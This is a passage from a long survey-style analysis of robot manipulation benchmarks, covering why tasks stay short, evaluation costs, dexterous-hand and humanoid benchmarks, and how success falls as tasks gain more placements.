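Table space is a documented limit on task length. *LADDER* stops at ten subgoals because more objects would get in the way of basic grasps. In *BuilderBench*, the gripper opens to 8.5 centimetres and the cubes are 4 centimetres wide, so a fully open gripper needs more than 2 centimetres of free space on each side of a cube. The number of arms also limits the tasks. Research laboratories usually use a single arm, so Heo and colleagues altered some of their furniture to let one arm assemble it.

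A crowded table could also make tasks more interesting. If one can stands in front of another, the robot has to move the front one first, which is an easy way to make the order of steps matter. So limited space explains why tasks have few independent placements, but not why they have so few constraints. *LADDER* avoids having objects block one another because it is meant to measure the effect of length alone.

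Goals about positions are easy to check, but nobody has an equally simple check for whether a room looks tidy. In Nair and colleagues' experiments, a block counted as placed if it was within 5 centimetres of its target. Even slightly more flexible goals take more work to check. Ghugare and colleagues allow any cube to fill any position in the target structure, so their program has to find the best match between cubes and positions at every step.

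Resets are a good reason to keep tasks short on real robots, where somebody has to put everything back by hand, but a poor one in simulation, where a reset takes one command. To help with resets on a real robot, Heo and colleagues wrote a tool that overlays the required position of each furniture part on the camera image, so that the person resetting the scene can match it.

Designers also have to make sure their tasks are possible. Ghugare and colleagues solved most of their 51 tasks by hand, using the same actions as the robot, and deliberately included a few structures they could not build. They admit that inventing new non-trivial tasks is difficult. Unlike most of the other causes, this difficulty applies to short tasks as much as to long ones.

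### The cost of running the test

The final ranking of the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge used 20 versions of each of the 100 tasks. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, give the mean length of the human demonstrations as 351.54 seconds, and the time limit is 1.5 times the mean for each task. A calculation from these figures gives the most simulated time that one system could use:

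100 × 20 × 351.54 × 1.5 = 1,054,620 seconds, or about 293 hours

Simulations of detailed houses run more slowly than real time. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which describes a system built for the challenge, estimates that its 1,000 public test episodes would take 1,275 hours if run one after another. By the same calculation, those episodes contain at most 146 hours of simulated time, or less if the system finishes some tasks early. Each simulated hour therefore takes nearly nine hours to compute.

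*vla-eval* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how long three older suites take to run, using software that runs many episodes in parallel. The table compares these times with those for BEHAVIOR. For CALVIN and SimplerEnv, the time to run episodes one at a time was calculated from the reported speed-up.

| Suite | Episodes | One at a time | Average per episode | In parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
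| SimplerEnv | 288 | 1.7 hours | 21 seconds | 8.5 minutes |
| LIBERO | 2,000 | 14 hours | 25 seconds | 18 minutes |
| CALVIN | 1,000 chains | 9 hours | 32 seconds | 33 minutes |
| BEHAVIOR 2026 | 1,000 | 1,275 hours | 77 minutes | 18 hours |

The hardware and policies differ, so the comparison is rough, but a BEHAVIOR episode costs about 180 times as much as a LIBERO episode.

General-purpose models are also expensive to test. He et al. describe a system that used GPT-6 Astra to control the BEHAVIOR robot. Its developers ran each of the 100 tasks only once, and preparation and execution together took an average of more than 70 million tokens and 400 minutes per task. He et al. note that repeated trials would be expensive. They also list two similar systems, whose developers tested them on only six and ten BEHAVIOR tasks. Cost probably limited those tests too.

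### Why researchers return to the same suites

*The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers, found that LIBERO, SimplerEnv and CALVIN account for over 70% of the papers that report simulated tests. Fewer than 30% of the surveyed papers use harder benchmarks. In *State of VLA Research at ICLR 2026*, Reuss (2025) reviewed a personal selection of submissions to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, and reports that 90% use at least one of the three suites. Reuss also calls LIBERO "basically solved".

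A paper on a new method has to compare it with earlier ones. Researchers who use LIBERO can copy the earlier methods' scores from published papers. On a new suite, they would have to run every earlier method themselves, which is difficult. LIBERO and ManiSkill2 need different versions of Python, and papers often leave out important settings. When Choi and colleagues gave one model the robot's position from the wrong source, its success rate on LIBERO fell from 97.8% to 42%. Confusing absolute positions with changes in position produces a score of zero.

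Choi and colleagues also collected published results for more than 500 models and found that researchers had tested 81% of them on only one benchmark. The reasons for this are inferred rather than measured. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* attributes the concentration to convenience and habit, while Choi and colleagues emphasise the engineering work. Both explanations are probably right, since the engineering is already done for a suite that everyone uses.

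### The case for narrow tests

With a short test, researchers can tell what went wrong. In a long one, such as a FurnitureBench assembly, a clumsy robot rarely gets far enough to show whether it can plan. Luo and colleagues note that most earlier work paired either simple skills with many objects or difficult skills with few. They consider this reasonable because generalising broadly often takes huge datasets, and handling difficult contact is a hard problem in itself.

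Short tests also make it easier to tell two policies apart. Suppose one policy succeeds at 50% of placements and another at 60%. Over 400 single placements, the difference would be clear. If each task instead required ten placements and the robot never retried, the two policies would finish about 0.1% and 0.6% of episodes. In 400 episodes, the better policy would succeed two or three times and the worse one probably not at all, a difference that could easily be due to luck. Scoring partial progress would recover much of the lost information, but 57.9% of the papers in the survey report only success rates.

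Researchers need to repeat experiments, which is easier when each run takes little computing power. Nair and colleagues trained their method five times on three blocks, twice on four and five blocks, and only once on six, because they lacked the computing power for more. The small independent team that won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge says it put winning ahead of careful tests of which components mattered. Testing 20 variants of a system takes about six hours on LIBERO at the speed Choi and colleagues achieved, but would take 15 days on BEHAVIOR with eight graphics processors.

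Small laboratories benefit most from this. Anyone with a suitable 3D printer and a Franka arm can reproduce the Functional Manipulation Benchmark. Established suites also let outsiders check published claims. Choi and colleagues reran six models on LIBERO, and every score was within about two percentage points of the published one.

This is a strong case, and a field that tested only household chores would learn more slowly. But a narrow test stops being informative once every good system passes it, and the best models now average above 98% on LIBERO. The argument also justifies keeping tests small, but a small test can still require steps in a particular order. The three-block structure in *BuilderBench*, for example, fits on any table, needs few moves and has a goal that a program can check from positions alone. Such tasks therefore can't be rare mainly because they are hard to run or score.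 More likely, most designers were interested in motor skill and new objects, and tasks that depend on order are harder to invent.

### What had changed by 2026

Pretrained models have done the most to weaken the old constraints. A system that can already recognise objects and reason about instructions doesn't have to discover by accident that blocks can be stacked, and it may need no demonstrations of the task. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* cites an evaluation on the 42 tasks of RoboDojo in which GPT-6 Astra, without training on those tasks, ranked above all 40 public policies in the comparison. Its weaknesses were precision and fast movement. Exploration is still nearly as hard as before for reinforcement learning from scratch.

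Simulation has become faster too. *Lodos* handles contact between detailed shapes about ten times as fast as established simulators. In *ComFree-Sim*, computing time grows only in proportion to the number of contacts, and scenes with many contacts run two to three times as fast overall. This helps with assembly and crowded tables, but does little for random exploration. In the example with one success in 1,000 tries, each added placement multiplies the tries needed by 1,000, so it would take three tenfold speed-ups to make up for one more placement.

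Evaluation is now practical for a well-equipped laboratory. Running the 1,000 BEHAVIOR episodes would have taken about 159 hours if they were simply divided among eight graphics processors, but better software reduced this to 18. Once researchers have adapted a model to Choi and colleagues' software, they can connect it to 14 benchmarks, so engineering effort is much less of a reason to test on only one. However, the software records only task success rates so far, and most models still need separate training for each benchmark.

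Generated scenes, such as those in RobotArena-∞, have made it easy to add variety, but mostly in objects and backgrounds, which benchmarks already varied. Designers still have to invent tasks in which the order of steps matters and make sure that they can be solved. Even then, other researchers have little reason to use a new benchmark until enough competing methods have scores on it.

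## What do benchmarks for dexterous hands and walking robots test and omit?

An arm with a two-finger gripper is one of the easiest useful robots to control. A hand with 20 or more joints is much harder, and so is a walking robot, which can fall over when it makes a mistake. Benchmarks for dexterous hands and walking robots have mostly tested whether a policy can control the body at all. Their tasks can be very difficult even with a single object and no decision about the order of steps, so a low score is often weak evidence about planning ability.

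### Many joints and shifting contacts

In BuilderBench, a low-level action for an arm and gripper consists of five numbers. *DexArena* (Ping, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests arms with 22-joint hands, which need 29 numbers per action, or 58 if the robot uses both arms. If each number could take just three values, there would be 243 possible actions with the gripper and about 69 trillion with one arm and hand. Learning algorithms don't try every combination, but random movements are far less likely to achieve anything with a hand than with a gripper.

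Contact is also harder to manage with a hand than with a gripper. A gripper usually closes on an object, holds it and lets go once. A hand that turns an object a long way has to release it with some fingers while the others hold on, because each finger soon reaches the end of its range. Each of the five fingertips can be clear of the object, gripping it or sliding along it, which gives 3^5, or 243, patterns of contact. The same finger movement can turn the object in one pattern and drop it in another. When people steered the simulated hand to unscrew a bottle cap in DexArena, it made contact 7.5 separate times per attempt on average.

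Ping and colleagues also measured how fragile such movements are by replaying the recorded actions from 4,112 successful human demonstrations, each from its original starting position. Only 78% of the replays succeeded. The rest failed because the simulator cannot restore every detail of the contacts, and tiny differences grew during the replay. The success rate was 98% for opening and closing things, 65% for insertion and assembly, and 38% for scooping up a tomato with a spoon. A person would have seen the tomato slipping and corrected the movement, but a replay cannot. A policy therefore cannot rely on a memorised sequence of actions, even one that has already succeeded from the same starting position.

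### From a block in the palm to a Rubik's Cube

Plappert and colleagues' 2018 release, which contained the Fetch tasks, also had four tasks for a simulated Shadow Hand, each with one subgoal. The hand has 24 joints, and a policy can control 20 of them independently. In one task, the fingertips have to reach given points. In the other three, a block, an egg or a pen lies on the upturned palm, and the hand has to turn it to a target orientation. Some versions also specify a target position. An attempt to turn an object lasts 100 control steps, or four seconds, and the final orientation must be within about 6 degrees of the target.

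Adroit (2018) added tasks with a practical purpose. A simulated hand moves a ball, turns a pen, opens a door and hammers a nail. The door has a latch, so the hand must turn the handle before it pulls, and no task in the suite depends much more than this on the order of its steps. Adroit came with 25 human demonstrations per task, which cut the practice that reinforcement learning needed to the equivalent of a few hours of robot time.

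Bi-DexHands (2022) has 20 tasks for two Shadow Hands, such as throwing an object from one hand to the other, lifting a pot and opening a bottle. It matches the tasks to stages in young children's motor development. It runs thousands of scenes in parallel, at more than 30,000 steps a second on one graphics card. Standard algorithms learned many of the tasks separately but mostly failed when a single policy had to learn several. The suite tests coordination and timing well, since a hand that closes too late misses the catch, but it has few tasks in which the robot could choose the wrong order of steps.

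In OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), a neural network learned to move the cube, while a conventional search program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out the list of face turns. The network therefore did not have to learn to plan a solution, which is difficult because a Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements and the result of a series of turns depends on their order. It received one subgoal at a time, either to turn the top face by 90 degrees or to roll the cube over so that a different face was on top. The network learned to do this from roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, in which the cube's size, its friction and many other properties varied, and then controlled a real Shadow Hand.

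The hardest Rubik's Cube scrambles take 26 quarter turns to undo. With the necessary rolls of the cube, OpenAI's test sequence had 43 subgoals. The robot hand completed all 43 in two of ten trials, a reported success rate of 20%. It completed at least 22, enough to undo an easier scramble that takes 15 turns, in six of the ten, a reported rate of 60%. If every subgoal has the same independent chance of success, completing all 43 in 20% of trials implies a success rate of about 96% per subgoal (0.963^43 ≈ 0.2).

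The control is impressive, and it was sensible to let an ordinary program choose the moves, because such programs already solve the cube in a fraction of a second. The experiment is evidence that a network can carry out a long series of delicate movements, but not that it could have chosen the series itself.

### Chaining skills in DexArena

Newer benchmarks have moved from single movements towards everyday tools and household objects. *DexJoCo* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on dexterous tasks, and they scored between 35.5% and 52.5%. The methods persistently failed at difficult two-handed tasks and precise contact, and their success dropped sharply when the scene's appearance changed.

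DexArena, from November 2026, aims to separate the difficulty of a skill from the difficulty of chaining skills. Its ten tasks have two to five stages each. To make juice, for example, the robot opens a fridge, moves an apple into a blender, closes the fridge, puts the lid on the blender and presses a button. Each of the 30 stages is also a separate task, with the same layout and success predicate. Most predicates must hold for several control steps, so an object about to fall doesn't count.

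In DexArena's demonstrations, a person typically takes between 2 and 24 seconds to complete a stage. The median stage times add up to 20 to 41 seconds for a full task, or about 400 to 820 control steps. These tasks are long for a hand benchmark but short compared with those in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, where demonstrations average almost six minutes.

Ping and colleagues trained six methods on 100 demonstrations of each stage. When the stages were tested separately, GR00T, a vision-language-action model, had the highest average, 61.4%. ACT, which imitates demonstrations and learns a separate policy for each stage, averaged 58.0%. Most methods nearly always opened the drawer, but only one ever put all three pieces of debris into a dustpan, in one of 50 attempts.

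The methods almost never succeeded when they had to complete the stages in sequence. Five methods have complete results, and only six of their 2,500 attempts at full tasks succeeded, all by ACT. The sixth method, another vision-language-action model called π0.5, has confirmed results for four tasks and had no successes on any of them.

ACT used the same policies in both tests, so its results show how much chaining the stages reduced performance. If the stages succeeded or failed independently, the success rate for a full task would be the product of the rates for its stages. The table compares this product with the measured full-task success rate.

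| Task | Stages | Product of ACT's stage success rates | ACT's success on the full task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet and pouring | 4 | 40% | 0% |
| Meal preparation | 3 | 39% | 0% |
| Package opening | 2 | 39% | 4% |
| Juice preparation | 5 | 16% | 0% |
| Drawer and plug | 3 | 14% | 0% |
| Nut and bolt | 3 | 1% | 0% |
| Furniture assembly | 3 | 0% | 8% |
| Office desk, pipette transfer, table cleaning | 2 or 3 | 0% | 0% |

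Multiplying the success rates of the separately tested stages gives an average of 15% over the ten tasks, but the actual average for full tasks was 1.2%. This is most likely because a stage tested separately begins with the arm near a standard starting pose. In a full task, it begins wherever the previous stage left the arm, the hand and the objects, and the policy may never have encountered such a position.

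Furniture assembly shows the opposite pattern because ACT never completed the last stage, fastening a screw, when tested on that stage alone. But ACT averaged 85% on the same stage in three unfamiliar kitchens, so its failure in the standard scene probably reflects some quirk of that scene.

DexArena's designers set the order of the stages, so the robot never has to decide what to do next. When the simulator detects that a stage is complete, it switches to the next policy or, for GR00T and π0.5, to the next instruction. Many of the stages do depend on each other. For example, the fridge must be open before the robot can take out the apple. DexArena's very low scores therefore reflect problems with skills and the transitions between them, and a better planner would not have raised them.

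### Knowing when a step is finished

*HandsOn* (Luo, He and colleagues, October 2026) leaves more of these decisions to the policy. It has 66 tasks for a robot with two arms and two hands, each with 20 controllable joints. Fifty tasks come with demonstrations. The other 16 have none and test whether a policy can apply what it has learned to new objects, combinations of familiar skills, and soft things like towels. Across the 50 main tasks, the 75th-percentile demonstration length ranges from 2.5 to 49.2 seconds, with a median of 12.7. A policy gets three times that length for each task. The 18,000 demonstrations total about 56 hours.

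The best of eight policies trained on all 50 tasks, OpenWAM, succeeded in 29.1% of attempts. It predicts future camera images as well as actions. Averaged over the eight policies, success depended heavily on what the fingers had to do:

- 51% for pushing or flicking an object without grasping it
- 43% for moving hinged or sliding parts, such as doors and drawers
- 35% for picking an object up and placing it or handing it over
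- 14% for working a trigger, button or knob
- 2.9% for using a tool on another object
- 2.2% for precise fits, such as inserting a peg

Tasks that took people longer had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.71. Length does not explain all of the differences, because after adjusting for duration and the number of demonstrations, Luo and colleagues still found success rates more than 20 percentage points lower for tool use and precise fits than for picking and placing. The tasks with precise fits even had slightly more demonstrations.

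In one dexterous-hand task, the robot has to move a computer mouse onto its pad and then click it, and the attempt ends if it clicks too early. This happened in 443 of 800 attempts. In 297 of those, the mouse hadn't moved at all, because closing the fingers around it was enough to press a button. A firm grasp is nearly always progress when a gripper picks up a carrot, but when a hand grasps a tool, it can trigger the last step first.

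Another task requires two knobs to be at their target angles at the same time. The left knob reached its target in 411 of 800 attempts and the right one in 416, but both were on target at once in 38, and five attempts succeeded. After one knob reached its target, the hand typically turned it too far about a third of a second later, while the other knob was still far from its target. This is a simple case of subgoals that interact, since the robot has to preserve one result while it works on the other. Scoring each knob separately would hide this problem, because each reached its target in about half the attempts.

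On the 16 tasks without demonstrations, all eight trained policies succeeded in less than 1% of attempts. Six of these tasks combine familiar skills in new ways and require the policy to judge from the scene alone whether a step is complete. Policies often started a later step too soon. In 311 of 399 attempts at a task that involves putting fruit in a bucket and then taking a photograph, they pressed the shutter before the fruit was in the bucket. In 340 of 400 attempts at another task, they moved the lid of a box before the lid of a pitcher.

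These are real ordering errors, and rare evidence of what happens when nobody prompts a dexterous policy between steps. However, only the instruction imposes some of these orders, as in some of LADDER's tasks. The policies had also trained only on the separate tasks, so they may have started whichever familiar movement the scene suggested. The results suggest that the policies don't keep track of a sequence, but the results are weak evidence about orders that physics imposes.

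Luo and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra direct control of the hands, without demonstrations. It succeeded in 5.2% of attempts on the 50 main tasks and 1.9% on the other 16, and it succeeded at least once on only 12 of the 66 tasks. For each movement, the model had to specify where the palms should go and up to 40 finger-joint angles. It had no ready-made grasping skill and no sense of touch, and 39% of all attempts ended because it reached its limit on replies.

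Its notes suggest that it often had the steps in the right order. In a task that starts with opening a laptop and ends with clicking a mouse, the model wrote that "neither object has yet visibly moved, so do not lift or click yet," but the attempt still failed. These notes are too few to show how well the model plans, but they are consistent with a remark by the test's designer in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that when a robot makes tea, "ordering the steps is the easy part" compared with physically handling the teapot.

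This may be true of making tea, where the order of steps is common knowledge, but it is less obviously true of building BuilderBench's unstable three-block structure. Current hand benchmarks rarely include anything similar. RuleSafe, which has 20 locking rules, is one of the few that combine dexterous hands with steps that the robot could do in the wrong order. A policy that cannot hold a knob steady will fail RuleSafe's tasks even if it has learned the rule.

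### Speed, balance and mazes

Benchmarks for walking robots grew out of research on continuous control, in which a program sets the torque of each motor many times a second. The Gym MuJoCo tasks, which OpenAI released in 2016, include a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a two-dimensional half-cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The reward at each time step is mainly forward speed minus a penalty for effort, and most of the bodies also get a bonus for not having fallen over.

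The DeepMind Control Suite (2018) made such rewards easier to compare. A policy receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and an episode normally lasts 1,000 steps, so the maximum score is 1,000. The cheetah's reward is its speed divided by 10 metres a second, capped at 1, so a policy that runs at a steady 6 metres a second scores 600. The humanoid's tasks are to stand, to walk at 1 metre a second and to run at 10, and it loses reward if its head drops or its body tilts.

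Walking tasks are good tests of continuous control. The humanoid has 21 motors, about as many as a dexterous hand has joints, and a small error in one can make the whole body fall. Exploration is also much easier in these tasks than in block stacking. A slightly faster stride immediately earns slightly more reward, so an algorithm can improve gradually without first having to complete a task by chance.

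Tests of a walking robot's speed and balance require few decisions about the order of actions. An episode of 1,000 control steps is long, but it has no subgoals, and each stride is much like the last. The legs must move in a certain sequence, but the right movement depends on the body's current position and speed, not on which parts of a job are already done. Running the first 50 metres in the wrong way cannot block the robot's path later.

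The same is true of real robots. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) describes a humanoid, Tiangong Ultra, that ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than the human world record. In the article, robotics researcher Wai-keung Fung points out that the track is predictable and the robot knows where to go. A robot handling laundry has neither advantage, because a shirt may be inside out or tangled with a towel, and it changes shape when the robot picks up a corner.

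Mazes also require the policy to decide where to go. In D4RL's ant mazes, a four-legged ant must walk from one place to another and is rewarded only on arrival. Heading straight for the goal can lead into a dead end, so the policy sometimes has to move away from the goal to reach it. The training recordings need not show the whole route, so the policy may have to stitch together parts of several recordings, as with D4RL's mixed kitchen data. OGBench has larger mazes and a humanoid version, and some of its datasets contain only short walks, which makes stitching unavoidable.

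The ant maze task tests long horizons and held-out combinations, but its combinatorial complexity is low because nothing the robot does changes the maze. In a maze with 50 open squares, the robot can be in only 50 places, and a basic search program finds the shortest route almost instantly. Adding three identical movable boxes would raise the number of arrangements to 50 × C(49, 3), or 921,200, and pushing a box into a corner could make the goal unreachable. Standard ant mazes have no boxes. OGBench has a variant in which the ant moves a ball to a goal, but with only one ball there are few subtasks to order.

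HumanoidBench (2024) combines walking with handling objects. It puts two Shadow Hands on a simulated Unitree H1, a full-sized humanoid, for a total of 61 motors. Of its 27 tasks, 12 are about moving the body, such as running, climbing stairs, crossing hurdles and getting through a maze. The other 15 involve objects, such as opening cabinets, unloading a truck, shooting a basketball and putting items on shelves in a given order.

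Several of these tasks have more subgoals than most arm benchmark tasks, but they are weak tests of planning because, as with FurnitureBench, control fails early. When HumanoidBench appeared, standard reinforcement learning struggled with most of the tasks, including some of the simpler ones. Results improved when a high-level policy could use a low-level policy already trained to walk or reach.

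### Ten tasks for a humanoid

General-purpose models have changed how researchers test humanoids. Two of them now rank above every dedicated robot policy in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) introduces AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, a simulated benchmark in which such models control a Unitree G1 walking robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a head camera.

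For each of ten tasks, the model first gets five practice episodes, each in a new scene. It can keep only the files it writes, which may contain notes, code and reusable skills. It is then scored on ten more scenes. It starts each one with only a copy of those files, so it cannot learn from one scored scene to the next. The rooms, lighting and layout vary between scenes, as do task details such as a melody or the height of a shelf.

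| Task | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Toy piano | The last keys pressed match the given melody |
| Chess | The board shows checkmate in one move, and the hand is open |
| Abacus | The beads show the correct sum |
| Box to shelf | The box rests on the right shelf, with the hands away from it |
| Dishwasher | One dish rests in the rack, with the hands away from it |
| Laundry | Every piece is in the drum of the washing machine |
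| Conveyor | The part is fully seated on a cart, and the hand is open |
| Pour-over coffee | At least 150 ml goes through the dripper, with at most 5% spilled |
| Watering plants | Every pot gets at least 60 ml, with at most 20% spilled |
| Navigation | The robot reaches the goal without moving a package |

A full success earns 100 points, and partial progress earns fewer. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average of 71.0, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Fable in 43 and Sol in 41. Partial credit added 10 points to Astra's average, which works out to about 26 points per failed episode. For a household robot, the rate of full success is usually more relevant than the average score, since a person still has to finish a job that is partly done.

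Every model succeeded in every navigation episode. Most models also played the full piano melody in most episodes, and Astra succeeded in every piano, abacus and conveyor episode. Those three tasks and navigation account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of the other 60 episodes, or 35%. In 90 dishwasher episodes, the models together got only five dishes into the rack. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

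The difference between 90 successes out of 90 and five out of 90 is far too large to be due to chance. The same models controlled the same robot, so for these systems, walking to a place is easier than putting a dish in a rack. Task length doesn't explain either failure, because the dishwasher task involves placing one object once, and the laundry attempts failed before the first item was in the drum.

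However, the results do not show that walking is solved and handling is not. Only one of the ten tasks tested navigation, and the robot just had to reach a goal without disturbing a package, with no stairs, hurdles or pushes from the side. The models also did well on several tasks that require hands. Piano and abacus tasks may be easier because the robot can press keys or slide beads without picking anything up. It has to keep hold of dishes and laundry while moving them, and laundry also bends. The conveyor task fits this explanation less well, because Astra succeeded every time even though the robot has to seat a part precisely.

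What a walking result measures also depends on how much the control interface does for the model. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models several kinds of control over a simulated quadruped, a simulated humanoid and other robots, from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. A model that sets each motor has to keep the robot upright, while one that can use a ready-made controller to walk to a point is tested mostly on navigation.

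*HomeBody* (Gu et al., 2026) uses the second approach on a real Unitree G1. GPT Astra calls existing skills for navigation, picking things up and opening drawers, and a spatial memory helps it find objects that are out of view. The robot gathered coffee bags and threw away old cartons in a kitchen it had not seen before. This is good evidence that a model can organise a chore with several parts, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model could learn to balance.

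AA-Robotics-Sim tests planning only lightly. The chess puzzle needs some thought, but the answer is a single move. The model has to play a melody's notes in order, but it is given the melody. Watering plants and loading laundry involve several objects, but the model can handle them in any order.

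## What happens when tasks get longer?

Most chores involve more than one object, so a household robot has to succeed repeatedly. *LADDER*, a benchmark from October 2026, measures how performance changes when a task gains more placements and little else changes. The shortest tasks have one placement, such as putting a carrot on a plate. Each longer task keeps those placements and adds to them, first with a spoon and eventually reaching ten placements. The objects stay the same size, so they are no harder to grasp, although the table gets fuller and the container gets larger. The time limit rises with the number of placements. Every system attempts the same 2,024 episodes across 145 tasks.

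The main policies tested were vision-language-action models trained on recordings of real robots, which mostly show the robot moving one object per instruction. The models had no extra training on the benchmark's tasks. When given the whole instruction at once, they succeeded in 85.4% of episodes with one placement, 26.9% with two, and none of the 216 episodes with five.

### Accumulated slips explain only part of the fall

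If each placement succeeds independently with probability p, a task with k placements succeeds with probability p^k. For p = 0.854, this gives:

- 73% for two placements
- 45% for five placements
- 21% for ten placements

The measured rates are far lower, so something besides accumulated slips must be going wrong. One possibility is that the longer tasks are of different kinds. Every task with one placement simply sends an object to a destination. The longer tasks include seven other types:

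- sorting objects into different containers
- moving objects from one container to another
- moving an object by way of an intermediate stop
- returning an object to a container it has already left
- moving everything except certain objects
- placing objects in a stated order
- choosing among identical objects

Looking only at tasks in which every object goes to the same place removes this difference. In the part of the benchmark based on SimplerEnv, the policy succeeded in 43 of 48 such episodes with one object, but in only 3 of 432 with two or more. Even if all three successes came from two-object tasks, the success rate for those tasks would be 6%, compared with the 80% expected if the policy failed on each object independently, as often as it does with one object. The changing mix of tasks therefore cannot explain the fall and, if anything, makes it look smaller.

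The wording of the instruction seems to matter a great deal. The policy almost always failed on instructions like "Put the carrot and the spoon on the plate." It succeeded in 19 of 48 episodes when instructions involving two or three objects were worded like "First put the carrot on the plate, then put the spoon on the plate." This wording asks for the same movements but adds a required order, which makes the scoring stricter. The most likely reason for the better result is that the second form reads like two of the short commands in the training data.

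Results from the Franka arm, which used a different policy, show even more clearly that length is not the only problem. The published success rates imply that the arm put six fruits and vegetables into one bin in at least 4 of 8 episodes. When it had to sort two of them between a plate and the bin, it succeeded in at most 3 of 24 episodes. Without an orchestrator, this policy often put objects in the wrong container. A second Franka policy, Cosmos-3, succeeded in all 16 episodes with one placement but only 8 of 64 with two.

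A large part of the collapse therefore comes from giving policies instructions unlike those they were trained on. Failing on unfamiliar instructions is a serious weakness in a household robot, but it is a separate problem from physical mistakes such as dropping one carrot in seven.

### How an orchestrator divides the work

An orchestrator tries to avoid long instructions by giving the policy one subgoal at a time. For the carrot and the spoon, it works like this:

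1. A general-purpose model looks at the scene and turns the instruction into a list: carrot on the plate, spoon on the plate.
2. The policy receives the first item and starts moving. It runs continuously and gives no signal when it has finished, so the orchestrator needs a trigger for the next step. The trigger can be a fixed time or the gripper opening after it has held something.
3. A model examines a new camera image and counts the carrots on the plate.
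4. If the carrot is there, the policy receives the next item. If not, it tries again, or the model writes a new list.

*LADDER* tested versions with different amounts of this machinery. All of them used the same policies to move the arm.

| What the policy receives | Success over all tasks |
|---|---|
| The whole instruction | 11.0% |
| One placement at a time, changing after a fixed time | 18.4% |
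| One placement at a time, changing when the gripper opens | 21.7% |
| As above, but a model checks the image and repeats failed placements | 25.0% |
| Correct placements from the simulator, with perfect checks and retries | 29.6% |

Splitting up the instruction gives the largest single gain, which fits the explanation that the policies have trouble with compound instructions. Checking and retrying add less, partly because the checks are unreliable. The model is right 88.6% of the time when it labels a placement as finished, but it detects only 61.8% of the placements that are finished.

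After a false success, the orchestrator moves on and never returns to the missing object. After an overlooked success, the robot goes back to an object that is already in place, which wastes time and can undo the work. On the Franka arm, orchestrated policies undid some finished placements, 62% of them by picking the object up again.

A retry also helps little if the robot repeats the same mistake. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* points out that deciding to try again does not determine how the next attempt should differ. The paper tests this on two steps in which a real robot handles the filter while making coffee. After a failure, retrying with the same policy completed the steps in 14% and 8% of trials. Adding a small network that used the history of the failed attempt raised the rates to 94% and 82%.

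### Replacing the trained policy with movement tools

The two most successful systems in *LADDER* do not use a trained policy to move the arm. PSP-Agent has a model list the placements and then call a pick-and-place tool for each. The tool finds the object with a depth camera, which measures the distance to every point in the image. It then calculates a grasp, tries it, and checks whether it worked, for example by confirming that the object has left its original position. If the tool fails, it returns a short explanation, for example that the gripper closed on nothing. The model can then choose a different tool, such as one that takes a pot by its handle or pushes it across the table.

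GPT-Policy leaves even more to the model, GPT-6 Astra, which chooses one action at a time, such as moving the gripper, closing it or looking up the three-dimensional position of a point in the image. Each episode takes about 52 calls to the model and costs about $4, compared with 13 cents for PSP-Agent.

The table shows how these systems' success rates change as tasks get longer. The figures in brackets are the rates expected if each placement failed independently, calculated from each system's success rate on a single placement.

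| System | 1 placement | 2 placements | 5 placements | 10 placements | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with the whole instruction | 85% | 27% (73%) | 0% (45%) | 1% (21%) | 11.0% |
| Policy with an orchestrator and visual checks | 80% | 58% (64%) | 8% (33%) | 3% (11%) | 25.0% |
| PSP-Agent | 80% | 71% (64%) | 27% (33%) | 8% (11%) | 40.1% |
| GPT-Policy | 90% | 86% (80%) | 52% (58%) | 39% (33%) | 62.0% |

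GPT-Policy's results are close to the simple calculation at every length, and PSP-Agent's are fairly close. These systems can follow long instructions, and their remaining failures are roughly what we would expect from errors accumulating across placements. The match is partly luck, since the systems retry failures and the kinds of task change with length, but the calculation is still useful for estimating how reliable a robot must be. To finish ten placements in 90% of episodes, a robot would have to succeed at about 99% of single placements, so GPT-Policy's failure rate per placement would have to fall from about 10% to 1%.

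The comparison is not entirely fair, because in simulation PSP-Agent and GPT-Policy received exact depth measurements and the exact camera position, while the trained policies worked from ordinary images. But exact depth is not enough by itself. CaP-X, which has a model write a program for the arm, also received it and succeeded in only 25.0% of episodes. PSP-Agent also kept its lead in a smaller test on real robots, where software estimated depth from camera images.

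PSP-Agent and the orchestrator with visual checks both use Gemini 3.7 Flash as their general-purpose model, so a stronger model can't be the reason for PSP-Agent's higher score. GPT-Policy differs from PSP-Agent in both its model and its tools, and the results do not show how much each contributed.

### Execution fails more often than planning

To test planning separately, *LADDER* gave ten models the starting image and instruction of each task and asked for the list of placements. The best two got 93.1% of the lists exactly right, and even a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, got 91.0%. The models were worse at keeping track of a task in progress. The best one judged every placement correctly in only 70.8% of images from the middle of an episode.

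Better plans would not have helped the trained policies much. Even with a correct plan and perfect checks from the simulator, they succeeded in only 29.6% of episodes. In many failures, the robot never grasped the next object. More time would not have helped much either, because in half of the failed episodes the robot placed no more objects after the first 28% of the time limit.

TiPToP, the task and motion planner in the comparison, is an exception. It failed to find a plan for 5% of placements in tasks with one placement and 74% in tasks with five. Before the robot starts, it has to find grasps and collision-free movements for the whole task, which is much harder than writing a list. It succeeded in 9.4% of episodes across all tasks.

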